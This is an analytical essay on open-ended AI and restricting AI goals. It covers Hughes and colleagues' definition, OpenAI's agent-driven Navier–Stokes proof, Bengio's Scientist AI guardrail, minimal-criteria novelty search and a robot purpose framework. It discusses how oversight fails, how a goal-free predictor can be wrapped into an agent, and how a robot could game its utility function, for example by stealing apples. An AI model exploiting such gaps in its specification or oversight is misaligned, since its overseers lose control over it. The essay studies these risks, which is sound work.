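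This covers only a model that does nothing but draw samples. An agent that reads its earlier results before producing the next one is not making independent draws. Hughes and colleagues accept this, noting that a foundation model's output depends on its context, the material it is given to work from, and that the model could in principle recombine ideas without end if something outside it checked them. Companies also retrain their models on new data, some of it from the models' own interactions.

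Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody is likely to be able to collect the data needed for superhuman AI efficiently in advance, because people rarely record how an idea developed, with all its failed versions. A system also has to adapt to what its observers already know, which changes as they learn from it. Hughes and colleagues don't claim that no dataset could ever be enough, since any superhuman system will have learned from a finite amount of data by the time it exists.

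This part of the argument concerns how to build an open-ended system and gives no extra reason to think that superhuman AI must be one. Its advice about building has held up well. Genewein and colleagues also expect that developers may overcome a shortage of good data by training on what their systems generate through interaction with simulations and the real world.

### Essential, but for which observer?

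Open-endedness is not sufficient for general superhuman intelligence, since AlphaGo was open-ended but could only play Go. It does not guarantee reliable play either. Hughes and colleagues cite work in which researchers searched for strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and found some simple enough for amateurs to learn. An open-ended system's discoveries also need not benefit anyone. *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (2026) makes this objection to open-endedness as an account of creativity, since a system may produce novel and learnable artifacts without regard for value or responsibility.

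A program that had found the perfect strategy for Go would be unbeatable, but it would not be open-ended, because no change could improve its strategy and it would stop producing new ones. The same applies in any domain where a system can reach the best possible performance. The claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended therefore assumes that the world's important tasks cannot be finished in this way.

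Science looks open-ended, but its size alone doesn't prove that it is. Zhu and Van Roy say that the field still lacks a rigorous definition of open-endedness. Their own definition requires that useful information keep coming, and they show that neither unlimited rewards nor an infinite set of possible actions is enough to ensure this.

Requiring the observer to be human creates a further problem. Hughes and colleagues conclude that progress towards superhuman AI requires systems that are novel and learnable for a human observer. But they also say that a system stops being open-ended for people once its artifacts become too complex for them to learn from. Such a system might still cure diseases and design better computers than anyone else. It would then be superhuman without being open-ended for people, which the claim rules out.

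The definition also allows other observers, such as a second AI or the system itself. Choosing one of them makes the claim more plausible, but the claim is then no longer connected to human understanding. A defensible version is that an AI that outdoes humanity at research must keep producing knowledge that is new to some observer able to follow it.

Even this version doesn't specify where the system's goals come from. AlphaGo met the definition with a goal its designers had fixed. So if the argument succeeds, it shows that superhuman AI must keep finding new things, but not that it must choose its own goals or be free to choose any goal at all.

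### The risks of a shared process

Hughes and colleagues treat safety as a property of people and AI working together. They describe AI systems building on AI knowledge, people building on human knowledge, and each learning from the other. Each of these transfers can go wrong, and they call solutions to these problems "minimum specifications" because a system that nobody can understand or direct would be of little use even if it did no harm.

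Some of the danger comes from what AI creates and does. A discovery may have both peaceful and military uses, and the danger grows if the system acts on it immediately. Hughes and colleagues see open-ended search as an aggressive form of exploration, so they hope to borrow methods that already limit exploration in other learning systems. Lim and colleagues' walking robot used such a method, but its designers had the advantage of knowing where the danger was.

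People also have to guide the search. Even a harmless system could spend its time on obscure theorems or useless proteins, and a good one would have to bring unexpected but important results to people's attention. Hughes and colleagues regard steering a system while keeping it open-ended as an unsolved problem, and the maze robots that Lehman and Stanley rewarded for approaching the exit show why it is hard. Designers could use existing work on objectives that preserve human control if open-ended systems were as easy to direct as ordinary learning agents.

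Society would have to adapt to inventions that nobody saw coming. Hughes and colleagues want decision-makers to be ready to change rules quickly after the fact, without waiting so long for information that a harmful technology becomes entrenched. They also worry about feedback loops like those behind sudden stock-market crashes. In a 2025 talk, reported in Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025), Hughes was more optimistic about culture. He said people are not afraid of raising children because education, institutions and norms surround children as they grow up. The comparison is less reassuring because AI systems can develop faster than children and can be copied. The report adds that the approach requires visibility, control and aligned incentives, which nobody can guarantee today.

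Finally, systems that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For example, two systems that are each open-ended could interact so that neither remains open-ended, and progress could then stop just when people needed an answer to a new danger. Hughes and colleagues therefore want safety measures that adapt as new failures appear.

### Human understanding as a limit

Hughes and colleagues hold that people can oversee a system only if they understand, at least in part, why its artifacts matter. They suggest designing systems that explain themselves or whose purpose is to teach. They also expect people to lose interest in a superhuman intelligence that they can no longer learn to follow. This seems to set a natural boundary, since a system remains open-ended for people only while they can understand it.

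But nothing stops a system from crossing that boundary. If its artifacts become incomprehensible, people may no longer call it open-ended, but it keeps running and may become more capable. Understanding works as a restriction only if somebody tests whether people are still learning and stops the system when they are not.

They would also have to decide which people to test. An average Go player stops learning from AlphaZero's strategies well before an expert does. If only a few specialists could follow a system, it would satisfy the definition for them, and everyone else would have to trust those specialists' judgment.

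The formal condition is also far too easy to meet, because it requires only that seeing more artifacts improve an observer's predictions, however slightly. Under the loss function from the previous section, 1 − 2^−(T − t), an observer predicting twenty artifacts ahead has an expected loss of 0.999999, and seeing one more artifact reduces it to 0.999998. The definition counts this as learning, but an observer who predicts this poorly could hardly oversee the system.

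Requiring a system's artifacts to be learnable limits them to what people can understand, but does not make them safe. Suppose a system designs a series of lock-picking tools. Each one surprises locksmiths, but studying it helps them understand the next. The series is both novel and learnable, and burglars can learn from it too. The easier a dangerous artifact is to understand, the more people can use it. A rule that excluded whatever people cannot understand would allow these tools, but it would block a proof that no human can follow, even if the proof were harmless.

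### Ten thousand agents and one question

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. In September 2026, a system of AI agents at OpenAI proved that the breakdown can happen, even if the fluid starts at rest and only a smooth force acts on it. A computer check in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, confirmed the result.

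OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes in some detail who decided what. After hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems, the company's staff set agents to work on all the open prize problems and a few other problems. They gave separate groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes question. Two versions called for a proof that flows always stay smooth, and two for a proof that they can break down.

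Nearly 100 agents then took about 50 hours to solve an easier problem about fluids without viscosity. This persuaded the staff to move agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, and they gave these agents the new result to work from. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the solution received such guidance. It had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started.

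So people chose the problem and changed the plan halfway through, while the agents worked out the mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) likewise describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The agents had a good deal of freedom in how they approached the problem, since staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, but nobody asked them to decide whether fluid flow was worth studying.

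In October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 more open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on roughly 9 per cent of them. The results cover most broad areas of mathematics. One shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8.

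These achievements are strong evidence that AI can make superhuman discoveries without choosing its own final goals. They count against the idea, which people might take from the title of Hughes and colleagues' paper, that an AI has to set its own agenda before it can discover something no human has. They don't refute the paper's weaker claim, which uses a definition that allows a fixed goal and concerns a much wider range of tasks than mathematics.

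They also do not settle whether fixed training data would have been enough. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and use one another's intermediate results. They spent days working through a problem with feedback, which is close to the kind of experience Hughes and colleagues think a system needs.

### Whose open-endedness?

Perhaps the open-ended system is the combination of people and AI. People supplied the questions, AI supplied answers, and both can now build on the results. Leech and colleagues report that four other papers in the October release cite the one on the zeta function, and that a proof about equations with fractional solutions depends on two other results from the same release. AI is therefore already building on knowledge produced by AI, as Hughes and colleagues describe. But a list of 4,000 problems is finite, so somebody has to write more for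 the process to continue.

People contributed more than the prompts. In Smithsonian Magazine, the mathematician Terence Tao calls such famous questions "lighthouses" because they attract the efforts of human scientists. They also attracted OpenAI, whose effort was prompted by a rumour that turned out to concern Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on related problems with AI tools, including OpenAI's. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

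A fair test would be to remove people from the process and see whether the AI kept finding worthwhile problems. OpenAI's account doesn't describe such a run. The island agents of Cloos and colleagues set their own goals, but they worked with cubes and a rock, and nobody needed the results. In his 2025 talk, Hughes emphasised that open-ended AI should define problems as well as solve them. This standard is more demanding than the 2024 definition, and the Navier–Stokes agents didn't have to meet it.

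Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, explain why that standard may be hard to meet. They argue that AI has succeeded mainly where people supply the problem, the concepts and a way to check the answer. Open-ended innovation also requires forming new concepts and judging them before anyone knows what they will be good for. They call the lack of the first ability the vocabulary gap and the lack of the second the verifier gap.

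They give the vocabulary gap a formal test. Let L(f) be the length of the shortest solution to task f that a system can find within its search budget, or infinity if it finds none. Let L′(f) be the same length after the system adds a new concept π, and |π| the cost of describing that concept. The concept is a real addition if it brings some tasks within reach for the first time and if, over a family of tasks,

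|π| + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f)

In other words, the concept has to save more than it costs. (As written, this doesn't quite work. A single task that was out of reach makes the sum on the right infinite, and then almost any cost is acceptable. Comparing only the tasks that the system could already solve would fix it.)

The mathematical results of 2026 mostly fit this description of AI working within a supplied frame. The Navier–Stokes problem had an official statement, and Lean could check the proof. Leech and colleagues note that the paper on the zeta function contains a new sieve, a tool for studying primes, but that its stated contribution is to make two existing methods compatible. But they also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who writes that nobody had imagined proving this result without proving the full Riemann hypothesis. Since Cao and Yang wrote in July, before either release, combining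 existing ideas has taken AI further than experts expected, so a system may need fewer new concepts to become superhuman than their argument implies.

If people continue to choose the questions, they can restrict an AI system's goals by approving only certain problems. An agent that works only on approved problems cannot adopt a forbidden final goal. But as in the example of the lion and the cow, this restricts only the goal, not the steps an agent takes to reach it, and 10,000 agents that can run code can take many different steps. OpenAI says that it kept the agents isolated and monitored throughout.

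This kind of restriction also depends on how many people can afford to ask the restricted questions. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, estimates that the text the agents generated for all the problems would cost $15 million at the public prices of GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model. About 43 per cent of that text, or $6.5 million worth, went into Navier–Stokes. Genewein and colleagues think the computing cost of a given AI task could fall by a factor of four each year. At that rate, the same work would cost about $1,600 after six years and $6 after ten. A few companies might agree on which questions to leave alone, but their agreement would have little effect once millions of people could put their own questions to a similar system.

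People may also stop learning from the answers. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* quotes one person who worries that mathematicians could lose what they now gain from struggling with a problem. OpenAI accompanied the Navier–Stokes proof with a plain description of a vortex that stretches and speeds up as it shrinks, and in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* it promised to explain future results more clearly. People need such explanations to choose the next question well, even though a computer can certify a proof without them.

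### Building it anyway

Jeff Clune, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on control and creativity by Ecoffet and colleagues, has since co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that works on self-improving AI. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune (2026) says he thinks that superintelligence could cure all diseases and create great abundance, and that these benefits outweigh the risks. He also believes that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should help to build it well.

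His remaining reason is that open-ended methods can improve safety. He and his colleagues have worked on programs that automatically search for surprising abilities and failures in AI models, so that developers can fix them. He seems right about this, because a search that rewards variety should find weaknesses that a fixed list of tests would miss. But the amateurs' victories over Go programs show that long exploration can leave a simple weakness undiscovered, so a search that finds no failure doesn't show that a restriction will hold.

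The main objection to Clune's position is that nobody knows how large the risks are. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) appeal to the precautionary principle, which they apply to mean that if a technology could cause a catastrophe and the likelihood is unknown, developers should evaluate the risk carefully before they take it. They cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence above 10 per cent. Clune takes the danger seriously, and he and Bengio both signed a 2024 paper in *Science* calling for more work on AI safety. But he gives no estimate of the risk in his essay, so readers cannot check his claim that the benefits are greater.

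Clune's belief that somebody will build self-improving AI in any case doesn't fill this gap. If he is right, he can't prevent it by staying out, but that doesn't mean he makes it safer by joining. Another careful company may develop better safeguards, but it may also speed up its competitors and leave everyone less time. Joining is worthwhile only if the safeguards help more than the acceleration harms, and the essay doesn't compare the two.

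### Capability without goals

Bengio and colleagues would rather separate intelligence from agency, the pursuit of goals through action. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would combine a world model that generates theories to explain data with a second component that uses those theories to answer questions. Its designers would train it to estimate how likely an answer is, and would not reward it for anything that happens in the world afterwards. This is the most severe restriction possible on a goal space, since the system would have no goals of its own.

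The proposal relies on keeping several theories in play at once. To judge an action, the system would average over the theories that fit its data D:

P(harm | action, D) = Σᵢ P(theoryᵢ | D) · P(harm | action, theoryᵢ)

Suppose one theory has a probability of 90 per cent and implies a 0.1 per cent chance that an action will cause harm, while a rival theory with a probability of 10 per cent implies a 30 per cent chance. The average, weighted by the probability of each theory, is about 3.1 per cent. If the system served as a guardrail for another AI and blocked any action with a risk above 1 per cent, it would block this one, whereas a system that used only the more likely theory would allow it.

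Scientist AI could also help with research. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good predictor can be used to design experiments, so science doesn't need an AI that pursues goals. This is compatible with much of what Hughes and colleagues say about knowledge. The system could propose theories and experiments, and people could run the experiments and use the results to improve the theories. The whole process might be open-ended even though only the people had goals. But Scientist AI is still a research plan, and the major mathematical results of 2026 came from agents.

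The main objection is that the goals may come back. Bengio and colleagues themselves consider how agency could emerge in a system not designed to have it. Their precautions include a training objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the real world. They would also ask the AI some questions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist, so that it couldn't gain anything by making its predictions come true.

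These precautions constrain the predictor but not its users. Someone could ask which action is most likely to achieve a goal, have a simple program carry out the answer, and then ask again. The predictor would have no goals, but the combined system would behave like an agent with whatever goal the user had chosen. Other developers may also build ordinary agents because they are useful, which is a version of Clune's point about inevitability. Bengio and colleagues think this could happen, which is one reason they want Scientist AI to serve as a guardrail. As a guardrail, it would protect people only from agents whose operators had agreed to install it.

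## The argument that endless novelty fits inside a fixed boundary

Scientist AI would make restrictions on goals unnecessary by having no goals. A less drastic approach is to let a system keep its goals but confine it to a region so large that it never runs out of new things to do. Logically, a system can stay within a boundary and still produce endless novelty, because the boundary applies to each artifact separately, while novelty depends on the whole sequence.

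### Unlimited room inside a boundary

A rule can exclude infinitely many things and still permit infinitely many. A rule that allows only even numbers excludes every odd number, but someone who obeys it can still name a larger number every day. Similarly, a rule that limits a system's output to theorems of arithmetic excludes all false equations and all emails, but the system will never run out of new theorems.

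An infinite supply isn't enough to satisfy the 2024 definition, because a system that lists the even numbers in order soon becomes predictable. Consider instead a machine that draws a random digit at each step, adds it to a growing sum and prints the result. Its first three artifacts might be

3 = 3

3 + 1 = 4

3 + 1 + 4 = 8

Every line is a theorem of arithmetic. Suppose that the observer knows how the machine works, and that the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the observer gave to the artifact. After t lines, the observer knows the first t digits and has a one in ten chance of guessing each digit still to come. The expected loss on line T is therefore

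E[ℓ(t, T)] = (T − t) · log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 · (T − t) bits

The machine is novel because the loss grows with T when t is fixed, and learnable because the loss shrinks as t grows when T is fixed. For example, the expected loss on the tenth line is 19.9 bits for an observer who has seen four lines and 3.3 bits for one who has seen nine. The machine meets both conditions for as long as it runs, while staying within arithmetic.

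It is also useless, which is why Zhu and Van Roy object to the definition. The example proves that a confined system can be open-ended, but not that it would become more capable. Arithmetic does contain far more than long sums. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no computer program can decide, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it has a proof, so no fixed method will exhaust the subject. People could still enforce the boundary by requiring a proof with every theorem, since a program can check a finished proof.

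### Why a finite supply runs out

Suppose that a system can produce only N different artifacts and that nothing about its output is random. If we fix the observer's prediction at time t, comparing it with the N possible artifacts gives at most N different losses. But novelty requires that every artifact be followed by a later one with a higher loss, which would take infinitely many different losses. Eventually the system produces the artifact that this observer predicts worst, and nothing after it can be more surprising.

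A Go program such as AlphaGo must eventually run out of new policies if it plays without randomness, because Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions and there are only finitely many ways to assign a move to each. The limit has no practical importance at that size, but it can matter quickly in a small world. When one element is banned in Gaven and colleagues' world, an agent has 15,925,248 permitted goals and would get through them all in about six months if it tried one every second.

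The proof fails if the artifacts are random. Imagine a lamp that is either red or green and has a 10 per cent chance of changing colour each minute. An observer predicts that it will stay the colour it was at the last look, and has a loss of 1 if this is wrong and 0 if it is right. After n minutes, the expected loss is

(1 − 0.8ⁿ) / 2

This is 0.10 after one minute, 0.18 after two and 0.244 after three, and it keeps rising towards 0.5 without reaching it. The expected loss grows as the observer predicts further ahead, and a more recent look always reduces it. The definition, read literally, therefore makes the lamp open-ended, though it has only two artifacts. The formal condition requires predictions to get harder, which can happen without anything new appearing. A restriction meant to leave room for growth needs a supply of things that are actually different.

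Narrowing the subject doesn't necessarily limit the number of new discoveries. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading Wikipedia's articles on elliptic-curve cryptography, a method of encryption. The articles stop being novel once the reader has understood them all. But people keep making discoveries in narrow fields through experiments and reasoning, so new results can keep appearing long after the reader has finished the articles.

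A different worry is that every computer is finite, whatever the boundary permits. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) concludes that no individual machine can be an unlimited source of novelty, so the novelty must come from outside it or eventually stop. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (2016) counts part of a finite system as innovative if it goes through a history that it could never have had in isolation. It also notes that a finite system might take longer than the age of the universe to start repeating itself. Isolating a restricted AI therefore limits its novelty more than banning certain goals does, because isolation also cuts off the outside source.

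### Novelty search with a pass mark

The logical argument shows only that new things exist inside a boundary. A search also has to find them. Lehman and Stanley's maze robots got lost once part of the outer wall was missing, so in 2010 the two researchers proposed minimal criteria novelty search, which adds a fixed pass mark. The program runs every candidate, measures how novel its behaviour was, and then sets the score to zero if the candidate failed the criterion:

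score(i) = novelty(i) if candidate i meets the criterion, and 0 otherwise

The method then breeds the next generation from high scorers as before. In a maze without walls, the criterion might be that a robot stays within the maze. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013) report in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* that, in the original experiments on two maze tasks, this method found solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or directed search.

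Gomes and colleagues also list the drawbacks. Someone has to know the task well enough to choose the criterion. If no candidate in the first generation passes, every score is zero and the search is random until one does. If the criterion is very strict, most changes to a passing candidate make it fail, and evaluating the failures wastes time.

Their progressive version, first published in 2012, avoids the need to choose a pass mark in advance. It starts with a mark so low that everything passes, then raises it in each generation g according to

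m(g) = m(g−1) + max(0, (v(g) − m(g−1)) · S)

Here v(g) is the quality score at a chosen percentile of the current population, and S sets how fast the mark moves. Gomes and colleagues used the median and S = 0.25. If the mark is 0.2 and the median candidate scores 0.6, the new mark is 0.3. If the median later falls below 0.3, the mark stays at 0.3.

The experimenters tested this on simulated robots that had to share one charging station, with 30 runs for each method. Directed search came close to the best possible score in 10 runs and found no workable solution in another 10. In some of the failures, one robot occupied the charger until all the others had run out of energy. Plain novelty search did well when it compared behaviour by the number of survivors and their energy. When the experimenters added movement and distance from the charger, it mostly explored new ways of moving that still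 ended with the robots running out of energy. The rising pass mark largely fixed this problem, and the search still found the same broad range of behaviours.

This is good evidence that a quality threshold need not destroy variety. But the threshold moves with the population, so it is not a fixed restriction, and it brings back some of the directed search that novelty search was supposed to replace.

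### Keeping the failures

A search may need to pass through forbidden regions to get from one permitted region to another. In *Constrained Novelty Search*, Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius therefore keep two populations of candidates, an approach they call feasible-infeasible novelty search. The program selects candidates that satisfy the constraints for their novelty, and candidates that violate them for how close they are to satisfying them. Parents breed only within their own population, but a child that belongs in the other population moves there. Permitted parents produce at least half of all the children, so that a small permitted population isn't overwhelmed.

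Liapis and colleagues used this to design maps for strategy games. A map was playable if open paths connected every player's base to all the other bases and resources. At the largest map size, only about 10 in a million random maps were playable. They ran each method 50 times, for 100 generations of 100 maps each.

When children combined parts of two parents, the two-population method found a playable map in all 50 runs, while minimal criteria search found one in only 7. Plain novelty search found one in 34 runs but could not retain it, because it did not reward playability. Its runs ended with an average of 0.1 playable maps, compared with 49 for the two-population method.

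The advantage depended heavily on how the program made new maps. When each child was instead an altered copy of a single parent, every method found a playable map in every run. With either constrained method, two playable maps from the final generation then differed on average in about 54 per cent of their squares. So a fixed boundary can leave a search stuck, but a better way to generate candidates may fix this without changing the boundary.

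### Changing what counts as new

The constraints can also stay the same while the program's measure of difference changes. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (Liapis, Martínez and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that designs spaceships for arcade games. Each ship is drawn in a 49-by-49-pixel picture. The ship must be in one piece and span at least half of the picture's height and width, and these rules never change.

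DeLeNoX alternates between two phases. In the first, it runs feasible-infeasible novelty search 100 times and collects the ten most novel permitted ships from each run. In the second, it trains an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress pictures and rebuild them, on these 1,000 ships. The network reduces each ship to 64 numbers that capture typical features such as edges and curves. The next search measures how different two ships are by the distance between their 64 numbers, so a ship is now novel if it differs in the features the network has just learned.

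Over six rounds, the designs went from simple V shapes to curves and jagged spikes. In a comparison run that kept the original measure of difference throughout, the ships remained much simpler, even though the networks that drew them had grown in the same way. Some simple ships still appeared in the sixth round of the main run, and Liapis, Martínez and their co-workers suggest this was because the program lost its earlier discoveries at the start of each round.

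They point out that the earlier searches could in principle have found all the later ships but were very unlikely to. Each ship is symmetrical and has at most one vertical bar in each column of pixels, so there are at most about 10⁷⁷ possible drawings. With that many possibilities, the search is much more likely to stall because it keeps looking in the same places than because no new drawings are left.

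DeLeNoX partly answers the view that real open-endedness must go beyond any fixed space. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018) separates novelties that fit a system's current model from those that force the model to change. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* goes further and argues that a system can improve indefinitely within a fixed language without ever gaining the ability to build a new one, an ability that the paper's account of open-ended intelligence requires.

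That is an argument against a fixed representation, which is different from a fixed restriction. A mathematician who invents the concept of a prime number can state and prove things that would have been very awkward before, but the results are still theorems of arithmetic, as anyone can check by replacing the word "prime" with its definition. In DeLeNoX, the measure of difference changed while the rules about size and connected pixels still applied to every ship. But the program always drew in pixels, so its designers never had to work out what the rules meant for a new kind of object. A system that invented concepts that couldn't be translated into the old ones would be a much harder test.

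### How strict a boundary can be

The most direct experiment on strictness used Chromaria, a simulated world of coloured creatures. A creature moves around, looks at the ground and may try to plant itself. If its colours match the ground closely enough, it stays there permanently and can reproduce. Otherwise the program removes it. In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) varied how close the match had to be over 50 runs, each lasting 350,000 reproductions and taking five to seven days. They measured variety by dividing the possible colour combinations into 216 groups and counting how many the population reached.

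| Required match | Runs | Average number of colour groups reached | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | The world hardly changed |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | Colours and behaviour changed steadily |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | Behaviour was the most diverse |
| None | 10 | 216 | The world changed chaotically, then stopped |

The strict rule kept the successful creatures nearly all alike, close to the magenta and blue of their first ancestor. This was not because few creatures could reproduce, since planting became more successful over time in every version that had a rule, including the strictest. A designer therefore can't judge how much a restriction limits growth by counting how many attempts it blocks.

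With no rule, every creature reproduced regardless of what it did. The ability to plant no longer made any difference, so random changes gradually destroyed it. Eventually no creature even tried to plant, and many crashed into walls. This happened in all ten runs. The failure doesn't show in the colour count, because those runs reached all 216 groups before they stagnated.

In the runs with a moderate or forgiving rule, the rule stayed the same, but the creatures also created new opportunities under it. A planted creature became part of the ground, so its colours gave later creatures new places to plant. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) describes a search based on a similar idea, in which mazes and robots evolve together. A maze can reproduce only if some robot can solve it, and a robot can reproduce only if it can solve some maze. A single run produced a wide range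 of mazes and robots.

These experiments can't show that the growth would continue forever. Chromaria's measure stops at 216. Novelty can level off in richer worlds too, as it did after about a month for AdA, an agent that Hughes and colleagues discuss. All the Chromaria runs started from the same ancestor, and the strict rule might have been less restrictive with a different one. Soros and colleagues say that more time can partly make up for a rule that is too strict.

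In *Say "Sul Sul!" to SimSim, A Sims-Inspired Platform for Sandbox Game AI*, Charity, Rajesh and colleagues (2020) measured how much variety a search loses, and how much quality it gains, when its results must meet a minimum score. Their program furnished a one-room house with objects from a list of 70, and a simulated person then lived in it for 100 time steps. The house's score was the person's final level of six needs, such as hunger and energy, as a fraction of the maximum, or zero if the person died. The researchers ran novelty search 20 times each with no minimum, a minimum of 0.1 and a minimum of 0.2, and each run generated 100,000 houses.

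The program collected an average of 181 novel houses per run without a pass mark, and about 62 with a mark of either 0.1 or 0.2. But without a pass mark, the average score of the houses in the population fell to 0.033, compared with 0.139 for a mark of 0.1 and 0.162 for a mark of 0.2. The best houses scored about the same in all three versions, averaging between 0.56 and 0.57.

The program collected two thirds fewer houses with the criterion, but the comparison is unfair because the program without a pass mark could collect a house simply for being different, even if nobody could live in it. Charity and colleagues don't report how many of the 181 houses collected without the criterion would have passed. If fewer than 62 did, the criterion increased the number of useful discoveries.

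### What the criteria leave out

These criteria required a robot to stay in a maze, a map to be playable or a house to keep someone alive. A program could test each of them quickly, but none was about AI safety. A comparable test for a dangerous goal would be harder to write, and may not be possible.

Even a simple criterion can allow things its designers would not have chosen. Charity and colleagues also tried a program that searched only for the highest-scoring house. In half of its final houses, a coffee maker had replaced the bed, because in the simulation coffee restored more energy than sleep and also relieved hunger. The restriction to theorems of arithmetic has a similar gap. It is a theorem that a certain large number is the product of two particular primes, but if a bank's encryption depends on that number, publishing the theorem could let criminals impersonate the bank.

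The algorithms also restrict which candidates may reproduce, but in most cases they don't restrict which ones the program may try. The map experiment shows this most clearly. When minimal criteria search made large maps by altering single parents, it let only playable maps become parents once it had found one. After 100 generations, about 68% of the maps were still unplayable because small changes to playable maps often blocked a path. The two-population method goes further and deliberately breeds candidates that break the rules.

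This does no harm if the failure is a bad drawing of a map, because the program can inspect the drawing and discard it before anyone plays the game. SimSim's program identified a house as unliveable when the simulated person died in it. A search for new chemicals or computer viruses that tested its candidates this way could do damage during the test, even if it never built on the result. It would need a check before the trial, like the learned model that predicted where Lim and colleagues' walking robot would end up.

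A check of this kind also has to be most accurate near the boundary. Liapis and colleagues note that the best permitted solutions often lie at the boundary, for example a cheap machine part that only just meets its safety standard. Their two-population method pushes rule-breaking candidates towards the boundary, where a small error in the check is most likely to let one through.

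## Proposals to derive an agent's goals from human purposes and interests

Several research groups give a system some representation of what people want or find interesting, and let it generate its goals from that. A designer who relies on pass-or-fail criteria has to think of each danger and write a test for it. With this approach, nobody has to list every bad goal, because the system has no particular reason to adopt most of them. But the representation has to be good, and remain good as the system learns to do things nobody anticipated.

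### Purposes, desires and goals

The most developed proposal of this kind comes from robotics. In *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) argue that robots that set their own goals may be "too open". Such a robot learns a little about everything within reach, including much that its owner will never need, and some of what it does may be unwelcome. They propose letting people state purposes, which specify what people want a robot to learn, do or avoid wherever it works.

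The framework has three levels. People have purposes, such as "sort the fruit into containers". The robot has desires, which are its internal versions of those purposes. (A later revision of the paper calls them "robot purposes".) Some desires are needs the designer builds in, such as keeping the battery charged, and others are missions the robot learns from its users. Goals, the lowest level, depend on the place. Sorting the fruit means putting bananas in a basket and pineapples in a crate in one kitchen, but apples in a pot and pears on a plate in another.

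To define a purpose, Baldassarre and colleagues take an abstract space E and a utility function u that gives every point in it a score. The purpose is the set of points whose score differs from zero:

P = {e ∈ E : u(e) ≠ 0}

For a user who wants apples in a basket on the table, the space might have two dimensions, the number of apples in the basket and the basket's distance from the right spot. Utility rises with the first and falls with the second. A negative utility marks something to avoid. The robot's desire D should inherit these scores, and its goal in a particular place is the set of observations that correspond to the desire:

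G = {o ∈ O : f(o) ∈ D}

Here O contains everything the robot's sensors could report, and f translates a report into a point in the abstract space.

Either step can fail. The alignment problem is to make the robot's desire match the human purpose. If a shopkeeper wants the robot to throw away rotten fruit but it learns to throw away brown fruit, it will discard the kiwis in every shop it works in. The grounding problem is to find the right goals for a desire in a particular place. A robot with a good concept of rottenness might still discard fresh bananas in a shop where the lighting makes them look spoiled. Baldassarre and colleagues count a robot as aligned if its goals and the human's goals correspond to the same states of the world, though they accept that a partial match can be useful.

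A purpose, like the general rule against water, can cover things that a list of forbidden goals would miss. "Do not harm living beings" could protect species the designer had never heard of, as long as the robot recognises them as living.

The abstract space can also leave out something that starts to matter only when the robot becomes more capable. A robot that can't leave the kitchen can fill the basket only with apples from the kitchen. If it learns to open the garden gate, it can fill the basket faster by stealing the neighbour's apples. The same purpose permits this theft, because neither dimension records where the apples came from, so the utility function scores the result just as highly.

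### A visit at night

Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate the framework with an imaginary robot that a user has just bought. In the 2024 version, the robot has three desires. A social need gives it a utility of 1 when it is with a smiling person. An energy need rewards it for touching the charger, and the reward grows as the battery runs down, so a robot with 30 per cent of its charge left receives 0.7. The third desire is a mission, which stays empty until the user fills it, for example by saying "well done" when the robot does the right thing.

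The user wants the robot to visit people during the day. It learns to do so, but it has no purpose that counts against visiting them at night. In the terms of the definition, a night visit has a utility of zero, so the robot has no reason to avoid one. When the user notices the problem, they add an avoidance purpose worth −10 for night visits. If the robot now disturbs someone at night and also recharges an empty battery, which is worth 1, the trip scores

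−10 + 1 = −9

The recharge comes nowhere near making up for the disturbance, and the robot does better to recharge without waking anyone.

This is a sensible way to repair a purpose, because the user only has to notice bad behaviour, not predict it. But the robot has to misbehave first, which is acceptable if the worst result is lost sleep. The method would fail the selective-discovery benchmark of Ecoffet and colleagues, which doesn't allow an agent to try a catastrophic behaviour even once.

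The penalty also discourages night visits without ruling them out. If the robot's other purposes are worth at most 1 each, a robot with fewer than eleven of them cannot gain from a night visit. A more capable robot that has eleven and could satisfy them all on one trip would score −10 + 11 = 1, so by this scoring it should go. Baldassarre and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement, in which the robot must fully satisfy some desires, such as those about safety, before any others affect its behaviour. This stops the other purposes from outweighing the penalty, but it also keeps the robot away from someone who has fallen in the night and is calling for help, unless the user thought of that exception as well.

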